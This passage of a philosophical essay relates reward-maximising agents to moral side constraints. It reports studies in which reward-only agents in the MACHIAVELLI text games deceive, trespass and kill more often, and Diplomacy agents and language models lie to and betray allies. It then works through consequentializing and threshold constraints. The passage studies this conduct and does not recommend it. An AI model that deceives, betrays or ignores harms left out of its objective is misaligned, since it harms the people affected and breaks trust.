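Missing a gate harms nobody, but the same calculation applies to any penalty that comes after the act it punishes. If the delivery robot's operator deducted reward for trespass only at the end of each contract, a robot with a short horizon would have little reason to avoid the garden, and some reason to prolong the contract and so delay the penalty. A longer horizon would strengthen the deterrent, but a designer who lengthens it by raising γ also increases what the agent will give up for later gains, as happened in Dota 2.

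### Text games with victims

The opponents in chess and Dota 2 have agreed to play and to risk losing. Story games raise more ethical concerns because the player can deceive, rob or kill characters. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In many scenes the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels record the points each choice earns and whether it involves any of 13 kinds of violation, including deception, theft and killing. Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise reward tended towards Machiavellian behaviour, and they tested ways to restrain them.

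Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, returned to the benchmark with a method that needs no retraining. They chose ten games and trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each, with game points as its only reward. They also trained classifiers, programs that estimate from the text whether an action involves a given kind of violation. When the agent plays, a weight α between 0 and 1 mixes its own action probabilities with those that the classifiers recommend:

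π(a) = (1−α)·P_reward(a) + α·P_ethics(a).

At α = 0 the agent plays only for points, and at α = 1 the classifiers determine its actions. Mujtaba and colleagues compared the results with those of an agent that picks actions at random and an "artificial conscience" from the 2023 work, which during training subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of any action that looks harmful. An oracle with access to the true labels shows how low violations could go. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that the random agent's total is 100.

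| Agent | Points | All violations | Trespassing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 197 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| Classifiers only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 83 | 65 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 44 | 34 |

The reward-only agent earned about two and a half times as many points as the random one and committed 62% more violations. It trespassed almost twice as often. The count covers a whole playthrough, so part of the difference may arise because an agent that gets further into a story has more opportunities to commit violations. But if points indicate progress, this can't be the main explanation, because the agent with the artificial conscience earned nearly as many points as the reward-only agent.

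That agent, the most informative one in the table, kept 93% of the reward-only agent's points while removing about nine tenths of the excess violations. On average, then, most of the extra violations were unnecessary for a high score. The reward-only agent seems to have committed them because, when two routes earned about the same points, its objective gave it no reason to choose the one with fewer violations. These are averages over ten games, though, and some rewards may well require a particular violation.

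Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as better aligned than the artificial conscience. At α = 0.5, their method commits slightly fewer violations, 100 compared with 106, but loses almost half the points. Its advantage is that an operator can adjust it in either direction after training. When the researchers reversed the classifiers on agents that already had the artificial conscience, killing and deception rose nearly to the levels of the reward-only agent.

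Steering an agent away from one wrong could also lead it to another. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, probably because the stories often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. The study also included a language model, LLaMA 2 7B, which scored little better than random play and committed about as many violations. The model was small and already old, so its results can't be used to predict how current models would play.

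The study varied how much weight ethics received relative to points, but not the agents' horizon. The comparisons carried over from 2023 also concern the agents' goal. The results show that reward-seeking agents do wrong when the score doesn't account for wrongdoing, but not whether a more patient agent would have done more of it.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set on a map of Europe, in which progress depends on alliances. Players negotiate before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules do not bind players to their promises, and a player can gain immediately by breaking one.

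Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, measured how much agents gain from being able to negotiate. They took agents that had learned to play without communicating and added a way to agree on contracts for the next turn. One kind of contract was a promise of peace, and another fixed exactly what each side would do. The agents judged a possible contract by simulating how the game might go under it. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not.

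The researchers then allowed agents to break their contracts. Even simple "deviators", which agreed to one move and made another when it suited them, won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. The researchers then gave the other agents a tendency to retaliate against anyone who broke an agreement. Once most of the agents did this, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept every contract. A deviator tuned to play against retaliators did best by breaking agreements very rarely. It still had a slight advantage, and retaliating put agents at a disadvantage, so the arrangement was not fully stable.

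The deviators aimed to win throughout. Their best course of action changed because the other players responded to them. Honesty became a means of winning, as a bishop is for AlphaZero, and an agent that keeps promises for this reason will break one when it expects no retaliation. The study kept the agents' trained networks fixed and did not test different discount factors. The theory of repeated games addresses how patience affects such agreements.

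Language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy, negotiating in ordinary English. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets models play without special training, and reported promises, scheming and betrayal among them. These players were following written instructions rather than maximising a discounted sum of game rewards, and the instructions made a large difference. Playing as France, a small model called Devstral-Small won three games out of ten with the basic prompt and nine with a prompt that told it to attack and condemned holding still.

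In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lying and sincere apology won over far more opponents than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. Lies therefore worked on Mistral-Small, which played all the other countries, but the test doesn't show that a model would choose to lie, because the researchers had ordered it to.

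OpenAI's o3 model, however, scored 3.1 points more than the Chinese model Kimi K2 when players could not communicate, but only 0.65 more when they could. A point corresponds roughly to one captured supply centre. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, its agreements restrained it even though breaking them might have helped it win. The evidence is thin, with 20 games per model in the main benchmark. The gap was statistically significant only without communication, but this doesn't establish that communication changed the gap.

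Breaking a promise in Diplomacy may not wrong anyone, because the players know that promises are not binding and many play because they enjoy scheming. An agent that betrays its ally breaks a rule of ordinary morality, but the rules of the game allow it. Diplomacy is therefore better evidence about when betrayal helps an agent win than about whether a system would betray someone who had a right to rely on it.

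### From a queen to a person

Set out in steps, the argument from chess to people looks like this:

1. The program gives up its queen when doing so improves its chances of winning.
2. In doing so, it gives up something that counts in its objective for the sake of a later gain.
3. A person would have the same standing in its calculations as the queen.
4. So it would give up a person if the later gain were large enough.

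The first step is true, but the second is false of AlphaZero because its objective contains only the game's result. The second would be true of OpenAI Five, which is also rewarded for gold in Dota 2, so OpenAI Five is the better example of a machine accepting a real loss for a distant gain.

Chess can't settle the third step, which depends on what the designer put into the objective. If the objective leaves people out, as AlphaZero's leaves out the queen, the conclusion is too weak. Even a small, immediate gain would be enough for the system to act against someone's interests, because the harm wouldn't count against it in the objective. Even a short-sighted delivery robot crosses the garden to save four minutes if the hedge already has a gap. The reward-only agents in MACHIAVELLI seem to have been in much the same position, since a penalty for harm removed most of their extra violations and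 lowered their scores only slightly.

If the objective instead penalizes harm to people, as OpenAI Five's penalizes a hero's death, the conclusion holds as stated. The system would accept the harm whenever the discounted gain exceeded the penalty, and γ would affect both the gain and the penalty.

The comparison with the queen is also misleading because AlphaZero usually protects its queen, since losing it usually means losing the game. People may be protected in the same way. The delivery robot kept to the road when crossing the garden put it at risk of a ban, and the deviators in Diplomacy kept nearly all their agreements once the other players punished betrayal. This protection lasts only as long as harming people is bad for the score.

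AlphaZero's habit of sacrificing pieces does not carry over to the real world. Its only actions are moves in a game, and a system that could hurt someone would be a different system with a different objective. Maximisers, in games or outside them, are indifferent to whatever their objective omits, except as a means to what it includes. That is a reason to worry about a badly specified reward, but it has little to do with looking far ahead. The experiments that varied the horizon, in Dota 2 and Skiing, had no victims, and the studies of deception and betrayal varied the goal, the instructions or the other players, not the horizon.

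AlphaZero will give up almost any piece for a better chance of winning, but it will not move a rook diagonally, however much that would help. Illegal moves carry no penalty, but its search considers only legal ones. Between 6% and 14% of the orders from the language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* were invalid, and the game software rejected these regardless of what the models stood to gain. A system could in principle treat a person's claim not to be harmed as a rule like this, rather than as something to trade, like a queen or a pile of gold. However, the rules of chess define exactly which moves are illegal and allow no exceptions, and it is disputed whether moral constraints are like that.

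## Moral constraints and rankings of outcomes

On one influential view, moral constraints work much like the rules of chess. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that they are side constraints, which limit how people may pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. On his view, a person's reasons for wanting to use someone else as a tool have no bearing on whether she may, just as a chess player's reasons for wanting to move a rook diagonally don't make the move legal. Other philosophers think a constraint is a heavy consideration to weigh against others, and that we can always rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes. If they are right, an agent that picks whatever scores best could respect constraints if it were given the right scores.

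### Side constraints, goals and penalties

The delivery robot's operator could take account of the garden owner's refusal in several ways. She could treat the damage as a cost and compare the price of new flower beds with the value of faster deliveries. She could attach a penalty to each crossing, but the robot would still cross whenever enough reward followed to outweigh it. She could give the robot the goal of minimizing the total number of crossings, but then it would cross once if that stopped two other robots from crossing. Or she could impose a side constraint, which would remove crossing from the robot's options before it compared them.

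According to Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, a moral view contains a constraint against a kind of act if the view forbids the act even when performing it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Common-sense morality contains such a constraint against breaking promises, since most of us think it wrong to break a promise just to stop two other people from breaking theirs. On this view, broken promises can't be merely bad things to minimize.

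Nozick drew on Immanuel Kant's idea that people have dignity rather than a price. We can exchange something that has a price for something else of equal worth, but nothing is equivalent to a person. Nozick added that people are separate. Portmore illustrates this with a man called Juan, who could suffer a severe ten-minute headache so that five other people avoid mild ones of the same length. Fifty minutes of mild headache may be as bad as ten minutes of severe headache, but each of the five would have only ten minutes of mild headache, which is not as bad as what Juan would suffer.

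Portmore thinks a different approach explains constraints better. In this approach, each person has an end, such as never breaking her own promises, that she can achieve only by keeping the constraint. This end ranks above reducing the total number of broken promises. Her other ends could in principle outweigh it, whereas no end can outweigh a side constraint.

Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes the disagreement over whether constraints have exceptions in terms of how strong reasons are. Under an absolute constraint against killing innocent people, the reason not to kill is always infinitely strong. Under a threshold constraint, the reason is finite but stronger than the value of not killing alone would justify. A person might then have to let several people die rather than kill one, yet be permitted to kill one to save thousands.

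Portmore points out that we can also write an exception into the description of the forbidden act. "Never kill an innocent person, except to save at least 1,000 lives" then becomes "never kill an innocent person without saving at least 1,000 lives", which has no exceptions. Both rules permit the same killings, so we learn little from knowing that a rule is absolute unless we also know how narrowly it describes the act.

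### The paradox of deontology

Moral constraints look odd when breaking one would reduce the total number of violations. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair describes a case in which Mary can murder an innocent person. If she refrains, Sally and Tim will each murder somebody else; if she commits the murder, neither will. Most people think she should refrain. But if murder is so terrible, why should she allow two murders when she could limit the number to one? Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. The question is the same, though more pressing, if refraining would lead to five murders instead of two.

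Appealing to how bad murder is doesn't help the deontologist, because a consequentialist can agree and tell Mary to minimise it. Rawling and his collaborator David McNaughton call this strategy the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner", since it can suck up whatever the deontologist objects to. Suppose someone could quell a riot by killing an innocent man. A consequentialist may agree that killing innocents to quell riots is so bad that it would be wrong here. She disagrees with the deontologist only in the far-fetched case where one such killing would prevent many others.

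The usual reply is that constraints are agent-relative, so that each person has a special concern with her own acts. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, adapts a definition on which a reason is agent-relative if we can't state it in full without referring back to the person who has it. "Everyone has reason to see that as few people as possible lie" gives us all the same aim, whereas "Everyone has reason not to lie herself" gives each of us a different one. Mary's aim is to commit no murder herself, so she would fail if she killed to stop Sally and Tim.

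Critics reply that this makes morality self-absorbed, as if Mary cared more about her own innocence than about the two people who will die. Schuessler takes the charge seriously. He holds that truthfulness, for example, is equally valuable in everybody, and he avoids saying that Mary's innocence is worth more from her point of view. But he thinks each person is accountable for her own lies and not for other people's lies that she could have prevented only by lying. A consequentialist, by contrast, counts the wrongs of all moral agents together.

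This removes the suggestion of vanity, but a consequentialist will ask why the accounts should be separate when a shared one would save a life. Some deontologists answer by appealing to the victim instead of the agent. The person Mary would kill has a claim against being killed, and that claim remains even though Sally and Tim have victims too. Nair accepts that this may be the right explanation, but says that the agents would still differ in what they ought to prefer. A special concern with one's own acts also leaves open whether Mary may murder once today to avoid murdering twice next year.

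A designer can easily make the reward agent-relative by counting only this robot's crossings. The robot then has no incentive to cross in order to keep other robots out, which it would have if the reward counted every robot's crossings.

### Rewriting a constraint as a ranking

Philosophers use the word consequentializing for building a ranking of outcomes under which choosing the best outcome gives the same verdicts as a non-consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the most general method, the Footian Procedure, named after Philippa Foot. It has these steps:

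1. List the acts open to the agent, and note which of them the original theory permits.
2. Describe the outcome of each act broadly, so that it includes the act itself and not only what the act causes.
3. Rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one.
4. If the theory treats some acts as morally better than others, rank their outcomes in the same order.
5. Let the agent perform any act whose outcome no alternative outranks.

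Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. The original theory forbids this, so in the consequentialist version Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise and they break theirs above the one in which he breaks his and they keep theirs. Both theories then require Abe to keep his promise. A bystander can rank the two outcomes the other way round, because the bystander doesn't have Abe's responsibility for Abe's promises.

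Graham Oddie and Peter Milne proved, from modest assumptions about goodness, that consequentialism can accommodate constraints even with one ranking of outcomes for everybody. Nair thinks they are mistaken and that cases like Mary's do separate consequentialism from its rivals. But Nair also thinks this divide matters less than most philosophers have supposed.

Philosophers who consequentialize have different motives. Earnest consequentializers, such as Amartya Sen and Portmore, think there is something right in the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. They want a theory that keeps this idea without utilitarianism's uglier verdicts, such as that one may kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. They adjust their judgments about acts and outcomes until the two fit together, rather than applying the Footian Procedure mechanically.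 In doing so, they may give up some of the original theory's verdicts.

Notational consequentializers, such as James Dreier, aim to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. They believe that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist twin with the same verdicts in every possible situation. Dreier regards the twins as one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

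Pragmatic consequentializers use rankings only for the mathematics. Seth Lazar rewrites his own deontological theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out what the theory requires when people are unsure of the facts. He doesn't believe the ranking explains why acts are right or wrong. An engineer who encodes a constraint as a reward does something similar, and she can also leave that explanation to others, at least while the robot stays in situations she has foreseen.

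The method also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism. If we assume that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, Kant's principle gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism. So being able to rewrite a theory as a ranking of outcomes doesn't show that the theory was about outcomes all along.

### Dilemmas, gimmicks and explanations

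Campbell Brown argues that some theories have no consequentialist twin. A theory might hold that in some situations every option is wrong, perhaps because the person has made conflicting promises. But if she has finitely many options and the ranking of their outcomes contains no cycles, at least one outcome has nothing above it, and the consequentialist has to permit the act that leads to it. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible, so the thesis about twins doesn't have to cover it. Martin Peterson replies that the ranking could contain a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each outcome has another above it.

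Brown denies that a consequentialist may use a circular ranking. A reward function can't express one anyway, because if outcome A has a higher number than B, and B has a higher number than C, then C can't have a higher number than A. An agent that maximises reward always has a best policy in a finite Markov decision process, so at least one course of action is always acceptable by that standard, even if every option carries a large penalty.

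Nozick complained that redescribing constraints in this way is a gimmick. The Footian Procedure does look like one, since it derives the ranking from the verdicts it is supposed to produce. This isn't a problem for notational or pragmatic consequentializers, who never claimed that the ranking was illuminating. Earnest consequentializers have to justify the ranking independently, so they appeal to Abe's special responsibility for his own promises, which many of their opponents also accept.

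The most serious objection, in my view of the dispute's structure, would be about explanation.

W. D. Ross held that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong, so a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness reverses the order of explanation. Earnest consequentializers answer that reasons to perform an act generally come from reasons to prefer its outcome.

Christopher Howard gives a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you must refuse is that the sixth person isn't yours to use. Howard argues that a consequentializer has to appeal instead to your preference for clean hands. The consequentializer can reply that the explanation may involve both the person and the preference, because respect for the sixth person gives you a duty to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill him.

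Schuessler compares theories that match only in their verdicts to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Until the seventeenth century it predicted the positions of the stars as well as its rival did, but it lacked the rival's explanatory power. Explanations matter in practice too, because a designer never has a complete list of verdicts. An operator who knows only that the garden is off limits can't tell what the robot should do when the house has a new owner. If she knows that it was off limits because the previous owner refused permission, she can ask the new one.

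### From a ranking to a reward

A consequentialist twin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but a reward-maximising agent needs numbers that it can discount and add up. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that this is no real restriction, because every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Whether a moral constraint can be expressed this way depends on what we require of the reward.

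If we ask only for good behaviour from an agent that optimises perfectly, a reward function can produce it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow a reward to depend on the current state, the action and the next state, so a designer can penalise an act as well as its effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that picks one definite action in each state, some reward makes that policy optimal. One way is to give a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. This is the Footian Procedure in numerical form, and it works at every discount factor.

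However, the designer must then know the right action in every state beforehand, so the agent has nothing left to work out. Skalse and Abate add that an agent rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. They therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce.

Even a simple rule of fairness can be too much for a reward that depends only on the current step. Suppose the robot alternates between a trip past Ann's garden and a trip past Bob's, and that crossing takes as long as going round. The operator would accept it crossing both gardens or neither, but not burdening one neighbour alone. Let a be the total discounted reward that the robot gains or loses by always crossing Ann's garden, and b the same for Bob's. The four policies are then worth:

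| Policy | Value compared with crossing neither | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross neither | 0 | yes |
| Cross both | a + b | yes |
| Cross only Ann's | a | no |
| Cross only Bob's | b | no |

For "neither" to beat "only Ann's" and "only Bob's", a and b must both be negative. But for "both" to beat "only Ann's", b must be positive, so no numbers satisfy these conditions. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that some sets of acceptable policies have no matching reward. Another of their examples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

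Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Such failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But a rule may have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any one reward working in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

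The operator can solve the two-gardens problem by adding a memory to the state. If the state records whether the robot crossed the last garden, she can penalise the robot for treating the next one differently. To find out which problems a memory solves, we need to know exactly what we assume when we sum rewards.

### What a discounted sum assumes

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) answers this with five conditions on preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over them. A reward for each step and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, can reproduce the preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions. For each condition, the last column of the table gives a moral view that conflicts with it.

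| Condition | What it requires | A view that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if only as equals | Justice and mercy are sometimes incomparable |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Peterson's ranking for dilemmas |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects doesn't change their order | Tossing a coin between two equally needy patients is better than simply picking one |
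| Continuity | Between a better and a worse outcome, some gamble is exactly as good as any outcome in the middle | An absolute constraint, if a violation is infinitely bad |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ | Violations count in full whenever they happen, but other rewards are discounted |

The last condition matters most for discounting. Suppose a trespass brings three parcels' worth of reward, and the operator considers each trespass as bad as losing two parcels, however far off it is. An immediate trespass has a net value of 1. For a trespass 100 steps away, with γ = 0.99, the reward is discounted to 1.1 parcels but the penalty is still 2, so the net value is −0.9. The robot would plan to keep out of the garden, then go in when the time came. If a single γ discounts both the reward and the penalty, the preference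 never reverses, but the robot gives less weight to later violations than the operator does.

The first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each step equal to the change it makes to the value of the whole history. This covers both the two gardens and violations that count in full. However, the agent may need a complete memory of its past, which can be more than any real system could store or compute.

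Memory does not help with an absolute constraint, because such a constraint violates continuity. Suppose the robot could deliver a parcel and earn a tip, deliver it without a tip, or kill a pedestrian. Continuity requires some probability of killing at which a gamble between the first and third outcomes is exactly as good as delivering without a tip. If the tip adds 1 and a death subtracts a million, that probability is about one in a million. If a death is infinitely bad, no such probability exists, because the gamble is worse than delivering without a tip however small the risk of death.

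Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that a reward made of two numbers can represent such preferences. The agent compares options on safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties, which gives safety lexical priority. How such an agent should choose when every option carries some risk is a separate problem.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can't reproduce a lexical ranking of policies, except in trivial cases such as when the two objectives always agree. The same is true of a ranking that requires the agent to reach a minimum on one objective and then maximise another. A single reward can combine several objectives only by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up.

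This fails when we compare a robot that stands idle all day with one that delivers parcels by road but has a tiny chance of straying into the garden. If keeping out has lexical priority, the idle robot ranks higher. With any finite penalty, the working robot ranks higher once its chance of straying is small enough. Ranking the idle robot higher looks absurd when the constraint protects a garden, but some people would want that kind of ranking for a constraint against killing. In a particular task, though, a large enough finite penalty may lead to the same best policy as an absolute constraint.

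Using numerical rewards also loses a distinction that matters to deontologists. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that reward comes in degrees, as goodness and badness do, whereas an act is simply right or wrong. In a reward-maximising system, it is natural to call an action right if it belongs to the best policy. A crossing with a penalty of 5 is then bad, but it is also right whenever the reward for the parcels makes up for the penalty, which believers in constraints deny.

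They add that a single number merges different kinds of reason. Someone who breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child does the right thing, but still has a reason to apologise. If saving the child scores 10 and breaking the promise scores −1, the total is 9, and we can't tell from the total that a promise was broken. Separate rewards in a fixed order of priority would keep the reasons apart, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order of importance varies between situations, so a fixed order will sometimes be wrong.

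A large penalty does not by itself show that a designer takes a constraint seriously. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language, which have meaning only through the preferences they express. If we multiply every reward by a million, the robot's ranking of policies is unchanged. A trespass penalty of 2 million when a parcel is worth 1 million is therefore no stricter than a penalty of 2 when a parcel is worth 1.

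### How patience crosses a threshold

A threshold constraint is easier to express as a reward than an absolute one, since it gives way at a finite benefit. But if the benefit is a discounted sum, the point at which it gives way depends on γ. Let T be the benefit needed to justify a single violation now, and suppose the violation brings a benefit of r at every later step. By the earlier break-even rule, with T in place of the immediate loss c, the constraint gives way when

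γ > T/(T+r).

A patient enough agent will therefore break a constraint with any finite threshold.

Under Portmore's threshold of 1,000 lives, the discount factor γ can determine whether it is permissible to kill one research subject to produce a drug that saves one life a year for ever. At γ = 0.99 per year, the discounted total is 99 lives, and the constraint against killing holds easily. At 0.999 the total is 999, and the constraint only just holds. At 0.9991 it is 1,110, and the killing becomes permissible.

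A high discount factor has this effect only if the future is long enough. If a better drug will replace this one after 500 years, this one can save at most 500 lives, and the constraint holds at every discount factor. If the future is endless, a designer could raise the threshold as γ rises to keep the constraint in force, but the threshold would have to grow roughly in proportion to the effective horizon.

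A similar worry arises about strong longtermism, roughly the view that in many of our most important decisions, the effects on the far future matter most. Its defenders generally refuse to discount lives merely because they are in the future, and the future could contain an enormous number of people. Even a slight improvement in humanity's long-term prospects might then exceed any finite threshold. Defenders commonly reply that the actions they recommend, such as work to prevent pandemics, don't violate anyone's rights, and that harming people for a distant benefit usually turns out badly. This may be true of the choices people now face, but the constraint would still give way if a violation did have the best long-run effects.

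A constraint can hold however patient the agent is, without being absolute, if we don't add up benefits to different people. Portmore's test for treating someone as a mere means compares people one at a time. A person who hasn't consented can reasonably refuse to be used if she stands to lose at least as much as any other individual stands to gain. The research subject would lose her life, and nobody the drug saves has more than a life at stake, so she can refuse. On this test, it doesn't matter how many years the drug stays in use or how close γ is to 1.

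## Breaking a constraint now to break fewer later

In the examples so far, the gain that might justify breaking a constraint has been parcels, points or lives. The gain can also be fewer violations of the constraint itself. *Patient-Relativity in Morality* (Hammerton, 2016) describes Alfred, who finds homicidal desires slowly taking over his mind. He correctly judges that unless he kills one innocent person now, he will soon give in and kill several. Suppose he would kill five. May he kill the one?

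Mary, who could murder one person to stop Sally and Tim from murdering two, can at least say that those two murders would not be hers. Alfred can't say this, because he will be the killer either way. Philosophers call his problem the intrapersonal paradox of deontology.

### Why agent-relativity leaves the case open

An agent-relative constraint against killing gives Alfred the aim that he himself does not kill. Given this aim, he should refuse if the Mafia threatens to kill five people unless he kills one. But the aim is ambiguous when all the killings would be his own. He might aim to kill as few people as possible over his whole life, or he might aim not to kill now, whatever he does later. Both aims are agent-relative, since they concern only Alfred's killings, but they conflict when killing one person now would prevent him from killing more people later.

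| Alfred's aim | The Mafia will kill five unless he kills one | He will kill five later unless he kills one now |
|---|---|---|
| As few killings as possible by anyone | Kill | Kill |
| As few killings as possible by Alfred | Refuse | Kill |
| No killing by Alfred now | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the last aim is also time-relative: it gives Alfred a special concern with what he does now. A rule can be time-relative without being agent-relative. In an example Hammerton takes from the philosopher John Broome, everyone must do whatever helps a miner who is trapped today, even if that means more miners go unsaved in future. Everyone has the same aim at any one time, but the aim changes as time passes.

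Many people would minimise the number of lesser wrongs they themselves commit. Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week and finds that he can help either Mark or the other two. It seems that Joe should let Mark down. Yet he should not let Mark down merely so that somebody else can keep two promises. This suggests that people may give special weight to their own wrongs without giving special weight to present ones. But the case is weak evidence about killing, because Joe has made promises he can't all keep, and letting Mark down only withholds help.

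Hammerton gives the arguments on both sides for a man who must break one promise tonight or five tomorrow. Someone who thinks he should minimise his broken promises asks why a promise should count for more just because it falls due first. An opponent replies that he would be using one person's claim on him to serve other people. She adds that if reducing the number of promises everyone breaks isn't a good enough reason to break one, it would be self-centred to break one to reduce his own number.

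### Constraints tied to the present

Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that the usual appeal to agent-relativity gives no guidance to someone who can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. Johnson rejects "mere agent-relativity", the view that people may violate constraints to minimise their own violations. She argues that constraints are relative to both agent and time, so the person must not kill the one now, even to avoid killing five later. In her view, this account fits the motivations behind constraints and answers both forms of the paradox.

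A defender of this view has to explain why the present is special. One possible explanation is that Alfred can decide what to do now, but can only predict or influence whether he kills later, much as he can only predict or influence whether the Mafia kills.

Portmore raises a difficulty for the example. If Alfred could refrain both today and later, he should kill nobody, which means refraining today. The dilemma arises only if his later conduct is outside his control. But then his later killings are less free than the one he is considering, and may not be morally comparable to it. Portmore doubts that a case in which all the acts are equally free is easy to construct. A deontologist can therefore deny that Alfred may kill, without treating the present as special, by arguing that a man controlled by a disease doesn't violate a constraint in the full sense.

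Another well-known case, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, supports Johnson's view less than it seems to. Kamm imagines a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and puts the body over it. Shooting would reduce the number of people he kills from five to one, yet it seems wrong. Portmore replies that the man already treated the five as mere means when he planted the bomb. He can't undo that, but he can still avoid treating a sixth person that way. So even someone who wants to minimise the number of times he treats people as mere means over his lifetime, rather than the number of deaths he causes, will refuse to shoot.

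Portmore also thinks a person could permissibly commit one murder if it were the only way to prevent enough others, say, dozens of later murders of his own or hundreds by other people. A time-relative constraint could have such a threshold too. If it has none, Alfred must spare one person today even if that means he will kill a thousand tomorrow.

### An argument from consistency

Côté (2021) defends the opposite conclusion in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*. Côté argues that if someone can avoid committing many rights violations later only by committing fewer now, she has a duty to commit the fewer, provided the rights she would violate later are at least as stringent. Côté derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice, such as dynamic consistency, which rules out predictably going back on one's own plans. We can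 reconstruct the argument by applying the same idea to preferences. Suppose Alfred will be able to kill one person on Tuesday, and that if he doesn't, he will kill five on Wednesday.

1. On Monday, all these killings lie in the future. Alfred should prefer a plan on which he kills one person on Tuesday to a plan on which he kills five on Wednesday.
2. If he should prefer a plan beforehand, he should still prefer it when the time comes, unless something relevant has changed.
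3. Nothing relevant changes between Monday and Tuesday.
4. So on Tuesday he should kill the one.
5. His duty on Tuesday doesn't depend on whether he happened to make plans on Monday. So he has the same duty if the choice takes him by surprise.

A time-relative agent who rejects this conclusion can waste effort. On Monday, when no killing is imminent, Alfred prefers the plan that kills one person and buys a gun for it. On Tuesday the killing is imminent, so he refuses to use the gun. On Wednesday he kills five people, and the money he spent on the gun is wasted. A hyperbolic discounter reverses its preferences in much the same way.

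A deontologist may challenge the argument by denying that Alfred should, on Monday, prefer the plan with one victim. Alfred could instead want to do whatever the constraint will require of him on each day, and then his preference never reverses. She may also say that something relevant changes by Tuesday, because a killing that Alfred foresaw has become one that he is about to commit. Côté's opponents think this change matters, so the argument can't assume that it doesn't.

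She could also accept that Alfred's preferences change and advise him to plan around this, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. On Monday Alfred foresees that he won't use the gun, so he doesn't buy it. His preferences still change, contrary to the second premise, but he never goes back on a plan and he wastes nothing.

### What the agent owes the victim

Neither side has yet said much about the person Alfred would kill. In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) bases constraints on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. He argues that this explains why people may not violate a constraint now to minimise their own violations overall, and that it avoids the charge that deontologists are too concerned with themselves.

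We can develop the idea in terms of claims. The person in front of Alfred has a claim that Alfred not kill him. Each of the five has a similar claim, and Alfred will wrong them if he kills them later. They may also have a claim that he take precautions, such as checking himself into a hospital. But they have no claim to somebody else's life, so Alfred can't meet their claims by killing the person in front of him. This explanation doesn't assume that the present moment matters in itself.

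Kamm's objection to agent-centred accounts applies here too. If Alfred spares the one, he will later stand in the same bad relation to five others. A minimiser will say that if avoiding that relation once matters, avoiding it five times matters more. To answer this, Steuwer's side must also claim that what Alfred owes to one person limits what he may do for the rest. Deontologists find that plausible, but consequentialists dispute the same claim in Mary's case.

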